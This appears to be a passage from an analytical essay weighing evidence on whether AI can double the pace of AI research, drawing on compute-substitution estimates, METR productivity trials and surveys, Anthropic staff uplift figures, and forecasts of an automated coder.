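The rule allows any speed-up with enough labour because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and compute. If the elasticity were 0.5, with the same 40% weight on labour, four times the labour would give 1.4 times the progress, and unlimited labour would give only 1.7 times, so progress could not double without more compute.

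So it matters a great deal whether researchers can make up for missing chips. They can to some extent, by choosing better experiments or testing ideas on small models first. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for chips at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024, so they looked at how strongly the companies shifted from people to chips.

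They got two incompatible answers. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which means labour replaces compute easily. When they counted experiments close in size to the newest models, it was −0.10. A negative value is meaningless in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean labour cannot replace such experiments at all. The answers differ because leading models kept growing, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive even as compute became cheaper.

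The data are too thin to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training. But a later estimate by Epoch AI, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is that only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If the true ratio of research to training computing was constant, its size would not affect the results. However, a ratio this uncertain could easily have changed over the decade, and Whitfill and Wu say that both of their estimates could then be wrong.

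### A doubling that has to be renewed

Discoveries also get harder to make as researchers use up the easier ones. The standard evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that sustaining Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also estimated that research productivity, or progress per unit of research effort, halved about every 13 years across the American economy.

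If AI research works like this, a one-off increase in effort speeds it up only temporarily. A company that doubles its pace uses up the easy discoveries twice as fast, and then starts to slow down. Research stays at double speed only if AI's contribution keeps growing.

It is therefore important to say what a speed-up in research is relative to. AI might double a company's pace of research compared with what the company could do without it, while measured progress stays steady because the problems have become harder. Progress might also double without any help from AI, because the company bought more chips. Whether benchmark scores rise steadily or speed up is thus only weak evidence of how much AI contributes to research.

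Bloom's findings support one part of Kokotajlo's 2023 argument, that a doubling takes less work while easy improvements are still available. But AI was also much worse at finding improvements then, and his argument holds only if the easier improvements outweighed that disadvantage.

### What trials and surveys have found

Coding is the easiest part of research work to study. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran the best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19% longer on tasks when AI was allowed.

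The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Sixteen people working on code they knew very well are not typical of programmers in general, but the gap between what they believed and what was measured is a good reason to distrust staff surveys.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Ten developers returned from the original trial, and AI now cut their time by an estimated 18%, making them 1.2 times as fast. The estimated cut for new recruits was 4%. Both estimates are consistent with no effect, since the margins of error run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

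METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger than these estimates. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and some people refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so their recorded hours are hard to interpret. By early 2026, this sort of trial had become a poor way to measure how much AI sped up the people who used it most.

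Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's own estimates. METR (2026) later asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated that AI multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

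Output can increase by more than its value does. In an earlier survey at Anthropic, staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive. But they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. Presumably most of that work was less important than what they would have done anyway, so counting it at full value overstates the benefit.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a much larger figure in the system card (a technical and safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company's technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would have been without AI. This figure is a geometric mean, in which answers of 2 and 8 average to 4 rather than 5. When Anthropic asked 16 employees about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, they estimated productivity gains ranging from 30% to 700%.

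A fourfold gain is hard to interpret. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes a useful test. If the reported gain is real, Anthropic should be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical employees had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour without tiring. Redwood would expect powerful AI much sooner if Anthropic passed this test, but doubts that the survey shows it does. The AI Futures Project mentions a private estimate of 1.7x for all AI research labour by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt.

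Cunningham and colleagues report another, larger figure from Anthropic, a roughly eightfold rise in the number of lines of code its engineers merged per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, especially when AI writes them, because it can easily produce long programs.

Even if the fourfold survey result were accurate, research speed could still have less than doubled. Under the rule with an exponent of 0.4, a factor of four gives 1.7 times the progress at fixed compute, and Greenblatt's 1.7x gives 1.24 times.

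### No sustained doubling by September 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was still well below its human engineers at automated AI research, and that the model's abilities were on the expected trend. METR's testing supported this assessment. In September, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

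This is the most direct evidence available on Erdil's threshold, but it comes from a single company judging itself. Anthropic has a reason to overstate the speed-up, since fast research impresses investors, and a reason to understate it, since announcing that AI is speeding up its own development invites regulation. It also has to estimate how quickly it would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe, so a speed-up of 1.8x would be hard to distinguish from one of 2.2x.

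Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI is already improving AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They looked at algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find a way to train an equally good model with less computing. In Epoch AI's data, multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by roughly 6.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually produces the same percentage increase in efficiency, because both have grown about threefold a year.

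For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must raise research effort by another factor of 2.7, or about 15% per point. Anthropic's fourfold survey result came after a rise of about 16 points since February 2025, when coding agents were new and had no clear benefit. Spread evenly, that is about 9% per point, which is too little for the loop to sustain itself.

The 9% figure could exceed the threshold if efficiency is improving faster than assumed. Estimates of that improvement range from 1.5-fold a year for small models, or 2.5-fold for the largest, to 10-fold. With the highest estimate and the same growth in effort, the threshold would be about 7%. Other corrections would widen the margin. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only labour. Converted to total research effort with the 0.4 exponent, it comes to about 3.5% per point,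 below either threshold. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

Erdil's claim concerned only a doubling of research speed, which could come from a large but one-off improvement in tools. A self-sustaining acceleration is a different event. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that research can speed up a great deal without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining, and that a self-sustaining process can begin before anyone notices an acceleration.

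### No fixed exchange rate

A speed-up compares the pace of research with AI to the pace without it, and the pace without it keeps changing. An AI company in 2026 has far more staff and chips than it had in 2023, so doubling the speed of its research now produces much more extra progress than it would have then. A doubling therefore can't correspond to a fixed number of dollars.

The two can still be compared by how capable AI has to be to reach them, using the Epoch Capabilities Index as a rough measure. So far, a tenfold increase in the leading company's sales has come with a rise of 15 to 26 points on the index, depending on whether one tracks Anthropic alone or whichever company led at the time. If that relationship held, growth from $100 billion to $10 trillion would take another 30 to 52 points.

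For research, one can start from the 16-point rise since February 2025 and assume each point raises labour uplift by the same percentage. Under the fixed-compute rule, doubling the speed of progress then requires labour uplift of 5.7x.

| Labour uplift after the 16-point rise | Total rise needed to double research speed |
|---|---|
| 4x (Anthropic's survey) | 20 points |
| 2x | 40 points |
| 1.7x (Greenblatt) | 52 points |

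If the staff survey is right, doubling research speed takes about as much extra capability as one tenfold increase in revenue. If Greenblatt is right, it takes about as much as two such increases, which is what Erdil said. The comparison therefore depends mostly on a number that nobody has measured well. It also assumes straight-line relationships, but revenue may level off, and each new point of capability may help researchers more than the last. Cunningham and colleagues think this growing benefit to researchers is likely.

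Revenue and research speed also affect each other. Better models bring in money, which buys chips for more experiments, and faster research produces better models to sell. A company that doubled its research speed early would probably reach $10 trillion sooner, if it could get there at all. So even if the two goals were equally hard in 2023, achieving one might make the other easier.

### Breadth and reliability

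The best argument for Erdil's comparison is that research is varied work in which mistakes have serious consequences. A tool that writes excellent code is of limited use if it can't diagnose problems in a training run. In 2023, Erdil expected AI to have trouble with this kind of debugging and with judging research directions.

He seems to have been right about debugging so far. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but the models have low success rates on complex debugging. His doubt about judgement looks weaker. When Anthropic compared models with its researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research, models from 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. But that comparison tested individual decisions, and choosing a research programme for the next year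 is harder to check.

The opposing argument is that an AI company doesn't need a tool with broad abilities. It has only a few thousand technical staff, who build the models, can test them months before customers do, and can train them specifically for their own work. In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra doubted that AI would soon learn unfamiliar skills as well as people do, but she expected it to accelerate AI research anyway because companies would train it on the tasks they needed.

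Cunningham and colleagues build a similar idea into one of their models, which separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that customers pay for. Research on algorithms suits AI because a computer can often check at once whether a new version runs faster. Most paid work has no such automatic test. In this model, research can speed up a lot with little effect on the wider economy, so doubling the speed of research would be much easier than reaching $10 trillion in revenue.

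These gains may be limited, because easily checked improvements can run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that already uses half of a chip's potential, so AI can at most double the code's efficiency. If training also depends on parts of the system that AI can't improve, the first gains speed up progress only temporarily. AI companies' advantages as early users are therefore more likely to produce a brief doubling of research speed than a lasting one.

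### What came first

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate passed $100 billion in the summer of 2026, before either company had reported a sustained doubling of research speed due to AI. The industry had thus completed the easier of Erdil's two steps, and this order is consistent with his view that doubling research speed was more like the second step.

This counts against Kokotajlo's claim in November 2023 that a doubling was easy at the time. Almost three years later, no company had reported a lasting one from AI, and in early 2025 AI slowed down the experienced programmers in METR's trial. In a scenario Kokotajlo wrote during the dialogue, researchers at AI companies claimed to be about twice as productive by the third quarter of 2025. Technical workers in METR's survey reported twice the value in March 2026. If one believes such reports, his guess was only about half a year early,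 though it was about the productivity of staff rather than the pace of research.

Kokotajlo may have meant an easier kind of doubling, one that includes progress from buying more chips. He mentioned the "massive overhang", the room to buy far more computing, and a company can speed up progress this way without any help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If Kokotajlo was including such growth, he could have been right that progress was easy to double, but his claim wouldn't answer Erdil, who was talking about what AI itself could do.

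Two further problems limit what we can infer from the order of events. Revenue is visible within weeks, while a doubling of research speed might go unrecognized for a year. Much of the revenue growth also came from coding agents, which help researchers too, so the companies did not have to make AI useful across the whole economy to reach $100 billion.

The more important half of Erdil's comparison remains untested. If companies sustain a doubling of research speed when AI revenue is $300 billion a year, he will have greatly overestimated its difficulty. If they don't manage it until revenue is in the trillions, his comparison will look accurate. In a METR forecasting study from August 2025, the median expert saw a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines training compute with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median among forecasters with strong records was 8%.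 Both groups evidently thought a very large acceleration was some way off, although the study asked about a tripling and Erdil's comparison is about a doubling.

### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project compares revenue and research on one scale by asking when each will reach the level that corresponds to the automated coder milestone. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

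The group's preferred method starts from coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method extrapolates uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the summer of 2026 was an uplift of 2x, with the added part doubling every five months. He put the automated coder at an uplift of 20x, so the added part must grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

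| Coding uplift in summer 2026 | Time to reach 20x |
|---|---|
| 1.04x (roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound) | 44 months |
| 2x (his median) | 21 months |
| 4x (Anthropic's survey) | 13 months |

The forecast date depends a good deal on the starting estimate of coding uplift, but only slightly on the uplift assumed for an automated coder. The group's full model sets that uplift at 32x instead of 20x, which adds less than four months. The group trusts uplift more than revenue mainly because an automated coder must by definition provide a large coding uplift, and the date changes little across a reasonable range of values.

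To forecast from revenue, the group extends the relation between a company's revenue and its models' abilities, then has to guess how much the leading company will be earning when the automated coder arrives. The definition of an automated coder doesn't include a revenue figure, so the guess could be $200 billion a year or $2 trillion. At the leading company's growth rate since the start of 2024, revenue would take 21 months to grow from the lower figure to the higher one.

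However, revenue is much easier to measure. The uplift method's five-month doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose answers rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken literally, those answers mean the gain above 1x doubled every two months. Kokotajlo settled on a slower rate because one model was unusually far ahead of the trend and because he deferred partly to colleagues who thought growth was slower. If people overstate the benefit by a constant proportion, the trend may still be informative, but if they overstate it more as their enthusiasm for AI grows, the true doubling time is longer.

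Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on uplift, on revenue and on the length of tasks AI can complete all gave nearly the same date, and he took this as some reason for confidence. The agreement is weak evidence, because all three forecasts use the same trend in AI capability and the same people chose the uncertain inputs. Those people tried to set the inputs without looking at the results, but admit they may have been biased towards their existing views.

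An automated coder would not necessarily double the speed of research. If researchers spend 40% of their time on code and AI makes that part 20 times faster, they work 1.6 times as fast overall. Under the rule with fixed compute, this speeds up research by about 20%. An AI that good at programming would probably help with other research tasks too, so the real effect should be larger. Still, the company could reach the milestone well before it reached Erdil's doubling.

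### Whether research is where the money is

Erdil later made a fuller case that research and the rest of the economy would be automated together. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), he and Matthew Barnett argued that people overrate research as a source of growth. Formal R&D accounts for only a modest part of the growth in American output per worker, less than investment in equipment does. They expected AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy.

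They also argued that research jobs require far more than abstract reasoning, because scientists have to run equipment, manage projects and work with other people. An AI that could do all of that could also do most other jobs, so it would already be earning enormous sums by the time it could fully automate research. If so, Erdil's comparison between research and trillions of dollars looks reasonable.

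But by the bottleneck formula, AI has to remove only half the work to double the speed of research, and it can leave the most difficult tasks to people. Erdil and Barnett's argument is much stronger for a tenfold speed-up, which requires removing nine tenths of the work, than for the twofold one he mentioned in 2023. AI research also involves less physical work than most science, apart from building data centres and making chips.

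Someone can agree that broad automation will produce most of the economic value and still expect research to speed up first. Research at a few AI companies is a tiny part of the economy, so speeding it up might add little to output in the same year. But the models that could automate other work would still arrive sooner.

Evidence from outside the AI companies doesn't yet favour either order. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. By that measure, broad automation had barely begun, even though AI companies' sales were already running at tens of billions of dollars a year.
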